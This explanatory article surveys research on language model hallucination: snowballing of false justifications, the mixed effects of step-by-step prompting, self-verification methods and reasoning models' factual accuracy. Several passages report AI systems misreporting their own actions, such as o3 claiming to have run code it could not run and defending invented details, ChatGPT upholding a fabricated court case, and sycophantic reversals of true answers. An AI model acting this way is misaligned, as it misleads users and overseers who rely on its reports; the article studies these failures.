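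Writers who say a number is not prime usually follow with a reason, most often a pair of factors, and rarely take the claim back. A language model that has wrongly said a number is not prime is therefore likely to continue with a pair of factors too. GPT-4 made this error in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, a study by Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023). It answered that 9677 was not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. In fact, 9677 is prime, and the product is 9685. When the researchers asked GPT-4 separately whether 13 was a factor of 9677, it said no.

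Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing, which means making further false claims to stay consistent with an earlier wrong one. They expected it when a model has to answer before it explains and the question requires several steps that the model can't complete before writing its first word.

The second property arises because transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence for each token. In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that, if certain widely believed conjectures in computer science are true, this limit prevents transformers from solving some problems, including testing whether a number is prime and finding a route through a network. The result applies only to problems above a certain size, so it doesn't prove that testing a four-digit number is too hard, but it explains why a model might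 need to write out its work.

### Testing models on 1,500 questions

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

- **Primes:** Is this number prime? The numbers were all primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the right answer was always "yes".
- **Senators:** Did any US senator from a particular state attend a particular university? The right answer was always "no".
- **Flights:** Given a list of 12 one-way flights between 14 cities, can someone travel from one city to another? The right answer was always "no".

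Every question in a set had the same correct answer, so a mistake led to a kind of false claim that was easy to check. A model that wrongly called a number composite would give false factors, and one that wrongly answered "yes" to the other questions would name a senator who didn't fit the question or include a flight that wasn't on the list.

GPT-4 began 95.7% of its replies with "Yes" or "No", and ChatGPT began 98.4% that way. Whenever the answer was wrong, the model went on to justify it. The researchers then asked the same model about the claim in that justification in a new session. For example, GPT-4 had answered that John P. Hale was a New Hampshire senator who attended the University of Pennsylvania. Asked in the new session where Hale had studied, it correctly rejected Pennsylvania and named Bowdoin College.

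The table shows how often each model answered wrongly and how often it later rejected the false claim it had used as support.

| Questions | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false claims rejected | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 68% | 37% | 75% | 93% |
| Senators | 31% | 64% | 87% | 74% |
| Flights | 82% | 97% | 88% | 94% |
| Published average | 60% | 67% | 83% | 87% |

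(For ChatGPT on senators, the paper gives 68.6%, but its own count of 98 out of 153 is 64%. The published average uses the higher figure.)

All the questions in each set had the same correct answer, so the error rates can't distinguish poor reasoning from a habit of giving one answer. A model that called every number composite would get every question in the first set wrong, but it would be right about most numbers, because most aren't prime. The error rates therefore don't mean that GPT-4 was wrong about 75% of numbers.

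The rejection rates for primes have a similar weakness. Every factor in the test was false, so a model that rejected all factors would score 100%. ChatGPT didn't do this, because it accepted most of its own false factors. But GPT-4's 93% rejection rate would be more convincing if the test had included some true factors.

Some of the false claims were not snowballed. GPT-4 named Willis Smith as a North Carolina senator who had attended Dartmouth College. He had not attended Dartmouth, but GPT-4 repeated the claim in a new session. The researchers excluded cases like this because GPT-4 may simply have had the fact wrong.

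The new session removed the earlier wrong answer, but it also replaced a hard question with an easier one. Checking whether 13 divides 9677 takes one division, while finding out whether 9677 is prime takes many. GPT-4 might have written the false factors because it never did the division, not to be consistent with its first answer. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to ask the easier question in the original conversation too.

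### Reasoning before the answer

If committing too early causes the problem, writing the reasoning first should help. Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to each question. In an expanded version of the study, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) also tested Meta's Llama 2 and wrote harder questions that combined three problems, such as whether any of three numbers was not prime. The table shows the combined results for all 1,500 questions in each condition.

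| Model and prompt | Wrong answers | Wrong answers supported by a claim the model later rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, original question | 902 | 619 (69%) |
| ChatGPT, step by step | 141 | 123 (87%) |
| ChatGPT, step by step, three problems at once | 903 | 691 (77%) |
| GPT-4, original question | 1,251 | 1,086 (87%) |
| GPT-4, step by step | 58 | 55 (95%) |
| GPT-4, step by step, three problems at once | 853 | 656 (77%) |
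| Llama 2, original question | 1,000 | 946 (95%) |
| Llama 2, step by step | 1,003 | 937 (93%) |

The instruction cut GPT-4's wrong answers from 1,251 to 58 out of 1,500 questions. The model still supported 55 of those 58 answers (95%) with claims it could reject, compared with 1,086 answers before. The percentage is high partly because of the test's design. No true fact can justify calling a prime number composite, so a model that explains a wrong answer must make a false claim. The percentage measures how often the model could recognise that claim as false, not how often it answered wrongly.

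Some false claims arose during the reasoning. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that there were three options from city E, although there were only two. It then listed two real flights and an invented one to city C, and relied on the invented flight in the next step. A wrong number early in the reasoning can have the same effect as a wrong "yes" or "no" at the start.

Combining three problems undid much of the improvement. With the step-by-step instruction, GPT-4 was wrong on 7.4% of single primes. If its errors were independent, it should have made at least one mistake on about 21% of questions with three primes, but it got 70% wrong. On senators, its error rate rose from zero to 60%. When the researchers read the replies, they found that the models had often gone back to answering before working out the problem. (One of the three numbers in the paper's printed example, 2171, is actually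 13 × 167, so either the example or the set contains a mistake.)

The instruction didn't help Llama 2 overall. Its error rate fell from 53% to 40% on questions about senators but rose from 50% to 73% on questions about primes.

These models are now outdated. Zhang and colleagues repeated the original test on newer versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March 2024 and again found high error rates. GPT-4 answered 76% of the questions wrongly and rejected 93% of the resulting false claims. Current models that reason before answering don't have to commit to a "yes" or "no" in their first token, so we can infer little from these figures about how often those models snowball.

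### Why models seldom take an answer back

A person who writes "13 × 745" might notice the mistake and cross it out. A language model can't delete a token it has written, but it can write "that is wrong" and start again. Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 do this in a few cases.

One proposed explanation is that training text contains too few examples of writers correcting themselves. Someone who drafts an explanation may make several mistakes and fix them, but readers usually see only the finished version. Pretraining therefore gives a model many examples of text that builds on what came before, and few of text that reverses it. The model also trains mostly on text written by people, but when it answers a question, it has to continue its own text, including any errors. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

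Changing how the software picks tokens didn't solve the problem. Higher temperatures left the error rates about the same. The researchers also tried Llama 2 with beam search, which keeps several possible replies in progress and selects the most probable one at the end. In principle, this could select a reply that began with the right answer over one that began with the wrong answer. Errors on primes fell from 50% to 35%, but errors on senators rose from 53% to 73%, and the average error rate didn't change.

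Another approach is to ask the model to review its work. Huang and others reported in 2023 that language models did not reliably correct their reasoning this way without outside feedback, and sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones. A request to look for mistakes doesn't indicate whether there are any. If the model treats the request as a hint that its answer was wrong, it may change a correct answer.

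*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tests whether models correct the same error in the user's text and in their own earlier text. Models often corrected it in the user's text but not in their own. Lack of knowledge can't explain the difference, because the error is the same in both places. This is better evidence for snowballing than asking an easier question in a new session, because only the apparent source of the error changes.

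The result also fits the explanation based on training text. Developers train assistants on many conversations in which the assistant corrects a user's mistake, but few in which it corrects its own, because the example replies rarely contain mistakes. Zhang and colleagues proposed training models on examples that give a wrong solution, then a phrase such as "Sorry, that was incorrect", and then the right solution. This could make corrections more common, but a model would still have to detect its own mistakes.

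### Errors that pass to another model

An unsupported claim can also persist beyond one reply. False references sometimes reappear later in the same conversation, and Yu and colleagues note that AI agents may save generated text in a memory that they or other agents use later. The researchers add that a saved false claim spreads only if an agent reuses it before something independent corrects it.

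*The Hallucination Snowball* examines this problem in pipelines, where each model builds on the previous one's output. The strongest model caught 87% of hallucinations at the first stage, but the researchers projected that it would catch only about 60–65% by the fourth. Checking the output only at the end was 2.3 percentage points better than not checking at all. Using the same checking tools at each handover instead cut the share of hallucinations that survived from 58.4% to 16.2%.

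This set-up differs from the yes-or-no questions, and it doesn't show that a later model defends a claim to stay consistent. A later stage may miss an error because it receives a summary without the original evidence. In both cases, a false claim is easiest to catch before anything else depends on it.

### When the user expresses doubt

ChatGPT could have withdrawn *Varghese* when Schwartz asked about it. But the text it had to continue contained several pages of its own earlier claims as well as his doubt, and only a reply that the case was real would be consistent with those claims.

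In 2025, the research organisation Transluce found a similar pattern in OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which invented actions as well as facts. For example, o3 claimed to have run code that it had no means of running, and when users questioned such claims, it sometimes defended them with further invented details. A user can look up a court case but may have no way to check what a model did before it answered. False claims of this kind have also become harder to spot since 2023, because many chatbots can now run code and search the web, so a claim to have done so may be true. Training may reduce such inventions, since in a test with a broken browsing tool, OpenAI classed far fewer of GPT-5's replies than o3's as deceptive.

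Professionals can meet the same resistance. In one study, Boston Consulting Group consultants used a language model for a business task and questioned some of its output. The model often responded by adding arguments for its original position instead of revising it. People normally test a colleague's claim by asking for reasons, because someone who has made it up may struggle to explain it. This test is less reliable with a language model, which can produce a fluent explanation for a false claim as easily as for a true one.

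A model that responds to a challenge with more arguments isn't always defending a mistake. If its original answer was right, explaining it further is what a good adviser would do. To measure unjustified persistence, researchers need to know which answers were wrong and compare how the model responds when its right and wrong answers are challenged.

### Giving up a true claim

Models also make the opposite mistake of giving up a true claim to please the user, which researchers call sycophancy. For example, a model might correctly answer that the capital of Australia is Canberra, then apologise and agree when the user replies that it is surely Sydney.

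The same model could defend an invented court case and abandon the correct answer, Canberra, because neither response requires a fixed attitude towards the truth. Both the model's earlier answer and the user's message affect which continuations are likely. "Is that a real case?" makes a confirmation more likely, while "No, it's Sydney" supplies a rival answer and makes an apology more likely. Post-training can strengthen both tendencies, because people may prefer replies that sound sure and replies that agree with them.

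Kumaran and others (2025) found that the models they tested held on to their first choice too firmly, but also gave too much weight to criticism of it. These findings are compatible because they concern different influences on a model's confidence. Suppose a model is 60% sure of an answer. Seeing that it has already chosen that answer might raise its confidence to 75%, although it has learned nothing new. An objection from an adviser who is only slightly better than chance might then lower its confidence to 40%, far more than such weak evidence justifies.

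Both tendencies appeared in *Mata v. Avianca*. Schwartz asked ChatGPT to argue for one side, and it gave the conclusion he wanted, followed by cases to support it. When he questioned one of the cases, ChatGPT apologised, in line with his doubt, but then defended the case, which kept its reply consistent with what it had already written.

A model's response to "are you sure?" is therefore weak evidence about whether its claim is true, because the model may stand by a false claim or abandon a true one. The checks by Zhang and colleagues suggest that a narrow question in a new conversation is more informative, although GPT-4's answers about Willis Smith show that a model can repeat a false claim there too. A reader can settle a claim about a court case by looking the case up in a legal database.

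### Training a model to confess

Developers have also tried to make models report their own failures. In 2025, OpenAI trained a model to write a "confession" after its main answer, stating whether it had followed its instructions and where it had fallen short. OpenAI rewarded the confession for honesty, separately from the main answer.

Rewarding the confession separately from the answer changes the incentive. Suppose a model reports a test it never ran, and a grader believes it and gives the answer one point. If the model lost that point by admitting the truth, training would favour hiding it. If the grader scores the confession only for honesty and leaves the answer's point in place, an honest confession earns more than a false one.

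This approach suits invented actions and snowballed claims, because the model may have the information to recognise them. GPT-4 could usually tell that its factors were wrong when the researchers asked about them separately. A confession can't reveal an error that the model doesn't recognise, such as GPT-4's claim that Willis Smith went to Dartmouth. It also leaves the false claim in the main answer, so it helps only if the user, or a program acting for them, reads the confession before relying on the answer.

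## Does asking a model to think step by step reduce false statements?

Adding "Let's think step by step" removed most of GPT-4's wrong answers in the snowballing experiment, where the questions required reasoning. The same instruction helps much less with questions that depend on remembering a fact, and in one test it more than doubled the number of false answers.

Chain-of-thought prompting, which either tells a model to think step by step or shows it worked examples, matters mainly for models without special training in reasoning, because reasoning models write out their steps without being prompted.

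### What the steps add

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method with problems such as how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example in the prompt gave only an answer, but when the example included its working, the model correctly calculated that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

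Writing out steps gives the model more computation, because it runs the whole network again for each token. A model that answers an arithmetic question immediately has to finish the calculation before it writes the first digit. If it writes 40 tokens of working first, it gets 40 more runs, and each can build on the earlier ones.

The steps also store intermediate results. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) compares them to a notebook that saves a person from holding every number in their head. The steps also delay the answer, so the model isn't generating reasons for a "yes" or "no" it has already given.

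Suppose someone asks a model for 47 × 86. The training text may never contain this product, but the model can build it from easier ones:

1. 47 × 80 = 3,760
2. 47 × 6 = 282
3. 3,760 + 282 = 4,042

Suppose a user asks a model for Adam Kalai's birthday. The model can write that Kalai is a computer scientist who studies hallucination, which is true but doesn't narrow down the date. If training did not leave the date in the model's weights, running the same weights again to write more reasoning won't produce it.

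Some questions fall between these two. To work out whether a pear would sink in water, an example from Wei and colleagues, a model has to recall the density of a pear and compare it with that of water. Writing out the steps may lead it to use a fact it would otherwise have left out. But if it recalls the wrong density, a valid comparison can still lead to a false answer.

### The first experiments

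Wei and colleagues wrote eight worked examples and put them in the prompts of several families of models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the largest GPT and PaLM models solved more than twice as many problems as they did without the worked steps. On problems that needed only one step, accuracy rose very little or fell. Models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters didn't benefit, because they wrote fluent but illogical steps.

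The researchers also tested explanations for the gains. In one variation, the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation it needed. In another, it gave the answer first and the reasoning afterwards. Neither variation did much better than ordinary prompting, so extra tokens alone weren't enough, and the reasoning had to come before the answer.

Wei and colleagues take the second result as evidence that the steps do more than activate knowledge from training. That seems right for mathematics, but the test can't show whether steps help a model recall a fact, because steps written after an answer can't affect that answer.

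### Large gains in mathematics, small ones elsewhere

In *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), Sprague, Yin and colleagues collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Step-by-step prompts raised average scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as following an algorithm, by 12.3 on mathematics and by 6.9 on logic. On other tasks, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

They then tested 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. The table shows the models' average accuracy when told to answer immediately and when told to think step by step.

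| Type of question | Immediate answer | Step by step | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
| Symbolic reasoning | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| Reasoning about everyday language, such as murder mysteries | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
| Common sense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

Small models now benefit too. Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters went from 16.0% to 47.8% on mathematics.

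Some of the knowledge questions also involve calculation, so the gain on them may not mean that working step by step improves recall. On MMLU, an exam covering dozens of subjects, as much as 95% of the improvement came from items with an equals sign in the question or the reply. All the knowledge tests were also multiple choice, so the model had to recognise the right answer in a list, which is easier than producing a name or date from memory.

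Sprague and colleagues split each problem into planning and execution to find out what the steps contribute. The model first wrote a plan, in the form of a program or a set of logical statements. When it then answered immediately, it showed little of the improvement seen with step-by-step reasoning. It did better when it worked through the plan step by step, especially in mathematics, but results were usually best when a Python interpreter or a logic solver executed the plan. The steps therefore help mainly with carrying out a calculation, which ordinary software does more reliably.

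### More steps, more wrong names

Accuracy on multiple-choice tests is a poor measure of how often a model invents things. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) measured this more directly in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. They asked Llama 2 70B Chat for lists, such as politicians born in Boston or (in a harder set) Mexican animated horror films. They also asked it for short biographies, with and without the step-by-step instruction.

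| Measure | Ordinary prompt | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Easier lists: right names per list | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Easier lists: wrong names per list | 3.93 | 8.92 |
| Harder lists: right items per list | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Harder lists: wrong items per list | 6.85 | 11.1 |
| Biographies: share of facts that a source supported | 41.3% | 41.1% |

On the easier lists, the instruction added one right name for every 25 wrong ones. Part of the increase may come from the scoring, because a separate program extracted the names from each reply and may have included some that appeared only in the reasoning steps. The instruction made almost no difference to the biographies, which don't have that scoring problem. Llama 2 is an old model, and the two sets of lists had only 56 and 55 questions, but we would expect this result if reasoning steps can't supply missing facts.

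### Tasks that get worse

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested whether step-by-step reasoning hurts models' performance on six tasks that people do worse on when they think in words. Models did clearly worse on three of them.

In one task, the model saw 15 strings of letters generated by hidden rules and had to judge whether a new string followed the same rules. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4% when it reasoned first, on a test where guessing would score 50%. Six of the other seven ordinary models also did worse. In another task, the model had to pick out a face it had just seen from five similar ones, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2%. Liu and colleagues suggest that words are a poor way to represent such patterns. For example, a description like "brown eyes, short hair" fits all five faces.

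The remaining loss seems to come from taking a shortcut. GPT-4o had to learn which of two labels belonged to each of ten vehicles by going through the list repeatedly with feedback. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten, while the licence plate identified every vehicle. When GPT-4o answered immediately, it learned the whole list in an average of 2.9 rounds. With reasoning, it took 12.5 and often hadn't finished after 15, because it kept applying the rule that worked for eight. Prompting it to match the licence plates eliminated the loss.

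The other three tasks gave mixed results. In a test of whether two statements contradict each other, step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of sentences but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73.2% to 68.2%. The researchers chose tasks where they expected step-by-step prompts to hurt, so their results don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. Newer models with a reasoning mode also had mixed results on common-sense questions in *BrainBench* (2026) and letter-by-letter tasks in *SyntaxBench* (2026).

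### Why the instruction now adds less

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, asked five ordinary models 198 graduate-level science questions, 25 times each. Average accuracy was higher with the prompt "Think step by step" than with one that asked for only the answer. The gains ranged from 4.4% for GPT-4o-mini, which could be due to chance, to 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

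Counting only the questions that a model got right all 25 times changed the result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still improved, by 10.1%, and GPT-4o hardly changed. The other three models declined, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, which dropped by 17.2%.

Thinking step by step can raise a model's average accuracy while making it less reliable. Suppose a model is asked an easy question and a hard one 25 times each. Without steps, it gets the easy one right every time and the hard one right 5 times. With steps, it gets the easy one right 24 times and the hard one right 15 times. Its average rises from 60% to 78%, but it no longer answers either question correctly every time. For someone who asks a question once and acts on the reply, an occasional error on an easy question may matter more than a better chance on a hard one.

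Most users would notice smaller gains than even these averages, because many of the models wrote some reasoning by default and part of the measured gain came from comparing them with a prompt that forbade it. Users who add "just give me the answer" may lower accuracy without realising it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also made replies 35% to 600% slower. For the reasoning models in the same study, it changed average accuracy by only about 3% in either direction.

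### Twenty steps at 98%

A longer chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent and the model never corrects them, the chance that all 20 steps are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. With 50 steps, it is about 36%.

Real chains can do better than this, partly because errors tend to cluster. One mistake leads to others, and a hard problem may contain several hard steps. Suppose 100 chains of 20 steps have 40 wrong steps in total, an error rate of 2%. If all of them fall in ten chains, the other 90 contain no mistakes. A model may also notice an error and correct it, or make one that doesn't affect the answer. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that had led one model to correct answers on GSM8K, and found that two had reached the answer by luck.

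Real chains can also do worse, because a model that gets 98% of separate questions right may be less reliable in the middle of a long argument. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, tested this with 2,500 problems and two small Qwen models, one ordinary and one trained to reason. When a model's answer was wrong, a larger model found the faulty step and, if it contained a false fact, turned that fact into a separate question. The small model then gave the right answer in nearly 70% of all the hallucinations.

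Some of those answers might have been right on any second attempt, so the surrounding text may not have caused every error. But if that text lowered the reliability of each step from 98% to 95%, the chance of getting all 20 steps right would fall from 67% to 36%.

Asking a model for longer reasoning can make its answers less accurate. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites research by Wu and others in which accuracy rose with the length of the chain of thought, then fell as errors accumulated. More capable models did best with shorter chains.

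### Sampling several chains and voting

One way to limit the damage from a slip is to run the whole chain several times. This procedure, called self-consistency, has three steps:

1. Ask the same question several times with a step-by-step prompt, sampling each reply at random.
2. Take the final answer from each reply and ignore the working.
3. Return the most common answer.

Suppose a model works out 47 × 86 in ten separate chains of thought, and the most common answer is chosen by vote. Four chains reach the correct answer, 4,042, while the other six contain different mistakes and reach six different numbers. A single chain would be right only 40% of the time, but the vote gives the right answer because the errors are scattered. If all six had contained the same mistake, the vote would have given the wrong answer.

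For Kalai's birthday, ten chains might produce eight different dates, with one appearing three times. The vote would return that date, although it is still a guess. The disagreement is more useful than the winning date because it shows that the model probably doesn't have the fact. A vote discards this information unless the software also reports how close the vote was. The consistency check in the SimpleQA experiment uses the disagreement by returning "I don't know" when two answers differ.

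### Checking the draft with separate questions

Dhuliawala and colleagues designed their own procedure, Chain-of-Verification, for factual errors. It uses the same model throughout:

1. The model drafts an answer. Asked for politicians born in New York, it includes Hillary Clinton.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would check it, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers each question in a fresh prompt that doesn't contain the draft. It replies that she was born in Chicago.
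4. It compares these answers with the draft and writes a revised version without Clinton.

They tested this on Llama 65B, an open base model, with worked examples in the prompt. The table compares the model's ordinary answers with those it gave using the best version of the procedure for each task.

| Measure | Ordinary answer | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| Easier lists: right names per list | 0.59 | 0.38 |
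| Easier lists: wrong names per list | 2.95 | 0.68 |
| Harder lists: share of items that were right | 12% | 22% |
| Biographies: share of facts that a source supported | 55.9% | 71.4% |
| Biographies: facts per biography | 16.6 | 12.3 |

On the easier lists, checking removed about three-quarters of the wrong names but also about a third of the right ones, and nearly two-thirds of the remaining names were still wrong. The biographies lost a smaller share of their supported facts. Multiplying the last two rows gives roughly 9 supported facts per biography both before and after checking, while the unsupported ones fell from about 7 to between 3 and 4.

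Leaving the draft out of the prompt matters because a model tends to repeat what its prompt contains. If the draft says that Clinton was born in New York, a model that can see the draft is more likely to answer "New York" when asked where Clinton was born. When the model wrote the questions and answers in the same text as the draft, 60.8% of the facts in its biographies had support. When it answered each question separately, 63.7% did. Adding a step that compared each answer with the draft raised the figure to 71.4%, so separation accounts for only part of the improvement.

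Separate questions can also be easier. Only about 17% of the names in Llama's original lists were right, but it answered about 70% of the checking questions correctly. Some of that difference may come from the direction of recall rather than from the draft. To list politicians born in New York, a model has to recall names from a place, while to check a name it has to recall that person's birthplace. As the reversal curse shows, a model can often recall a fact in only one direction.

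The wording of the check also matters. On the harder lists, open questions such as "Where was she born?" gave better results than yes-or-no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim phrased as a yes-or-no question, whether or not the claim was true.

The procedure still relies on what the model can recall. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the procedure may confirm a wrong answer without outside data, particularly in specialised fields. If a model consistently gives the wrong date for Kalai's birthday, a separate check will return the same date. In the biography test, Chain-of-Verification did better on common facts than Perplexity AI, which searches for documents, but worse on very rare ones.

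### What to expect from the prompt

For a user of an ordinary model, the likely effect depends on the question:

| Question | Likely effect of "think step by step" | A better option, if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| A long calculation or logic puzzle | More accurate, unless the model already shows its working | Have the model write code and run it |
| A one-step sum or a famous fact | Little change, with an occasional new slip | Ask normally |
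| A question that combines several familiar facts | Sometimes better, but one false fact can spoil the answer | Check each fact in a new conversation |
| An obscure date, name or citation | No new knowledge, and possibly invented support | Look it up, and allow "I don't know" |
| A list of people or works | Possibly a longer list with more errors | Ask about each item separately |
| A pattern that is hard to describe, such as a face | Often worse | Ask for the answer alone |

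Some questions belong in more than one row. To work out how old Kalai was when *Why Language Models Hallucinate* came out, a model must recall his date of birth and subtract it from the publication date. Working step by step makes the subtraction more reliable, but the age will still be wrong if the model has invented the date of birth.

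## Do models trained to reason make up fewer facts?

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3, a more powerful reasoning model than its predecessor o1. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o3 hallucinated more than o1. DeepSeek, however, had earlier reported that the SimpleQA score of its own reasoning model, R1, rose after reasoning training.

Both o1 and o3 are reasoning models, so the PersonQA result doesn't show that learning to reason makes a model invent more facts. It also doesn't show that o3 had learned fewer facts, because a model that declines fewer questions can give more correct answers and still have a higher hallucination rate.

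The trend from o1 to o3 didn't continue either, as GPT-5 with reasoning gave fewer wrong answers than o3 on SimpleQA at about the same accuracy. To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers have compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, and the same model with reasoning on and off.

### Twelve pairs of models

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared 12 reasoning models with their closest ordinary counterparts, usually the models from which the reasoning training had started. They grouped the pairs by training method:

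- **Demonstrations, then rewards:** The developer fine-tunes the model on long chains of thought, then uses reinforcement learning to reward right answers to problems that a program can check.
- **Rewards only:** The developer skips the demonstrations.
- **Demonstrations only:** The model learns from chains of thought, usually written by a stronger reasoning model, and never goes through reinforcement learning.

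The table shows the percentage of right answers, first for the ordinary model and then for the reasoning model.

| Training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, then rewards | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| | GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Rewards only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
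| | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Demonstrations only | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four models with both stages of training improved on both tests, though by less than five points. The three trained on rewards alone got worse at TriviaQA. The five trained on demonstrations alone had mixed results, but each averaged lower across the two tests than its ordinary counterpart.

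Yao and colleagues conclude that training with both stages tends to reduce hallucination, while either stage alone tends to increase it. But they measured accuracy, which doesn't distinguish a false answer from no answer. Some of the reasoning models got stuck in loops. When asked for a line from the television series *House of the Dragon*, DeepMath-Zero kept repeating an invented quotation and never gave a final answer.

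Such loops appeared in 14.7% of DeepMath-Zero's failures on TriviaQA, or about 10 of every 100 questions. They could account for up to half of its 20-point drop. A model stuck in a loop never finishes its answer, so these failures are useless to the user but aren't confident falsehoods.

The researchers also asked each question ten times and measured the model's confidence as the share of replies that matched the most common answer. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.114 to 0.156 with DeepMath-Zero's training, but shrank from 0.146 to 0.120 with GLM-4-Z1-32B's. A further test, which used probes of the models' internal states, is hard to interpret because nearly all the probe accuracies in the paper are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores, which suggests a mistake in the table.

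The pairs also differ in more than the number of training stages. Each developer used its own data and rewards, and GLM-4-Z1-9B wasn't trained from the ordinary model it is paired with. The two Qwen3-32B scores come from one model with reasoning switched off and on, so they don't measure the effect of training. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test would need stricter controls. In a survey of reasoning models, Hu and colleagues, including Yao, also treat the effect of the full procedure as unsettled.

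### The same model, better on short answers and worse on long ones

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested two pairs of models on six sets of prompts that call for long answers, such as biographies. A program split each answer into claims and searched the web for evidence to support them.

| Model | Share of claims with support | Supported claims per answer |
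|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.4% | 21.9 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 |

Compared with its ordinary counterpart, QwQ gave answers with more supported claims, but the increase in unsupported claims was larger. R1 did worse than V3 on both measures, although it had done better than V3 on both of Yao's tests.

These results are compatible, because a short question asks for one fact, while the number of claims in a long answer depends on the model. A chain of thought could help R1 recall a particular date and still lead it to make up other details. Chen and colleagues suggest another cause, that reasoning training concentrates on mathematics and programming and neglects facts. Either explanation would fit their comparison.

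GPT-4o more often preferred the less accurate answers when it judged which responded better to the prompt. It chose QwQ's answers over Qwen2.5's in 68% of comparisons, and R1's over V3's in 55%. If human raters have similar preferences, training on those preferences wouldn't correct the problem.

### Switching reasoning on and off

Some models can answer with or without a chain of thought, so the two modes can be compared without differences in training. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five sizes of Qwen3 the TriviaQA questions in both modes. The table shows percentages of all questions.

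| Parameters | Right without reasoning | Wrong, then right with reasoning | Right, then wrong with reasoning | Right with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 24.7 | 12.3 | 5.4 | 31.6 |
| 4 billion | 39.8 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 46.1 |
| 8 billion | 52.2 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 56.4 |
| 14 billion | 59.1 | 10.5 | 6.8 | 62.8 |
| 32 billion | 61.2 | 10.2 | 6.3 | 65.1 |

Reasoning improved accuracy by four to seven points at every model size. But when the eight-billion-parameter model used reasoning, it missed about one in seven of the questions it had answered correctly without it.

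When asked which country administers Christmas Island, the model correctly answered Australia without reasoning, but with reasoning it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. Wang and colleagues read reasoning chains that had turned right answers into wrong ones and often found phrases such as "But wait" and "I'm getting confused".

Reasoning may not have caused all of these changes, because random sampling can also change an answer. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in either mode, then half the time it will be right in one mode and wrong in the other. The sampling settings also differed slightly between the modes. The overall gain is therefore more reliable than the number of answers that changed.

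The gain fits the earlier finding that these models hold some facts they don't normally produce. Reasoning can bring up related facts, such as a singer's band when the question is about a song, that make the right answer more likely.

### Longer reasoning

Yu and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Zorik Gekhman and others, *Thinking to Recall*, in which the extra computation from longer reasoning helped a single model recall more facts. But reasoning chains that contained a wrong fact led to right answers less often than other chains. This doesn't prove that the wrong fact caused the wrong answer, because a hard question could produce both.

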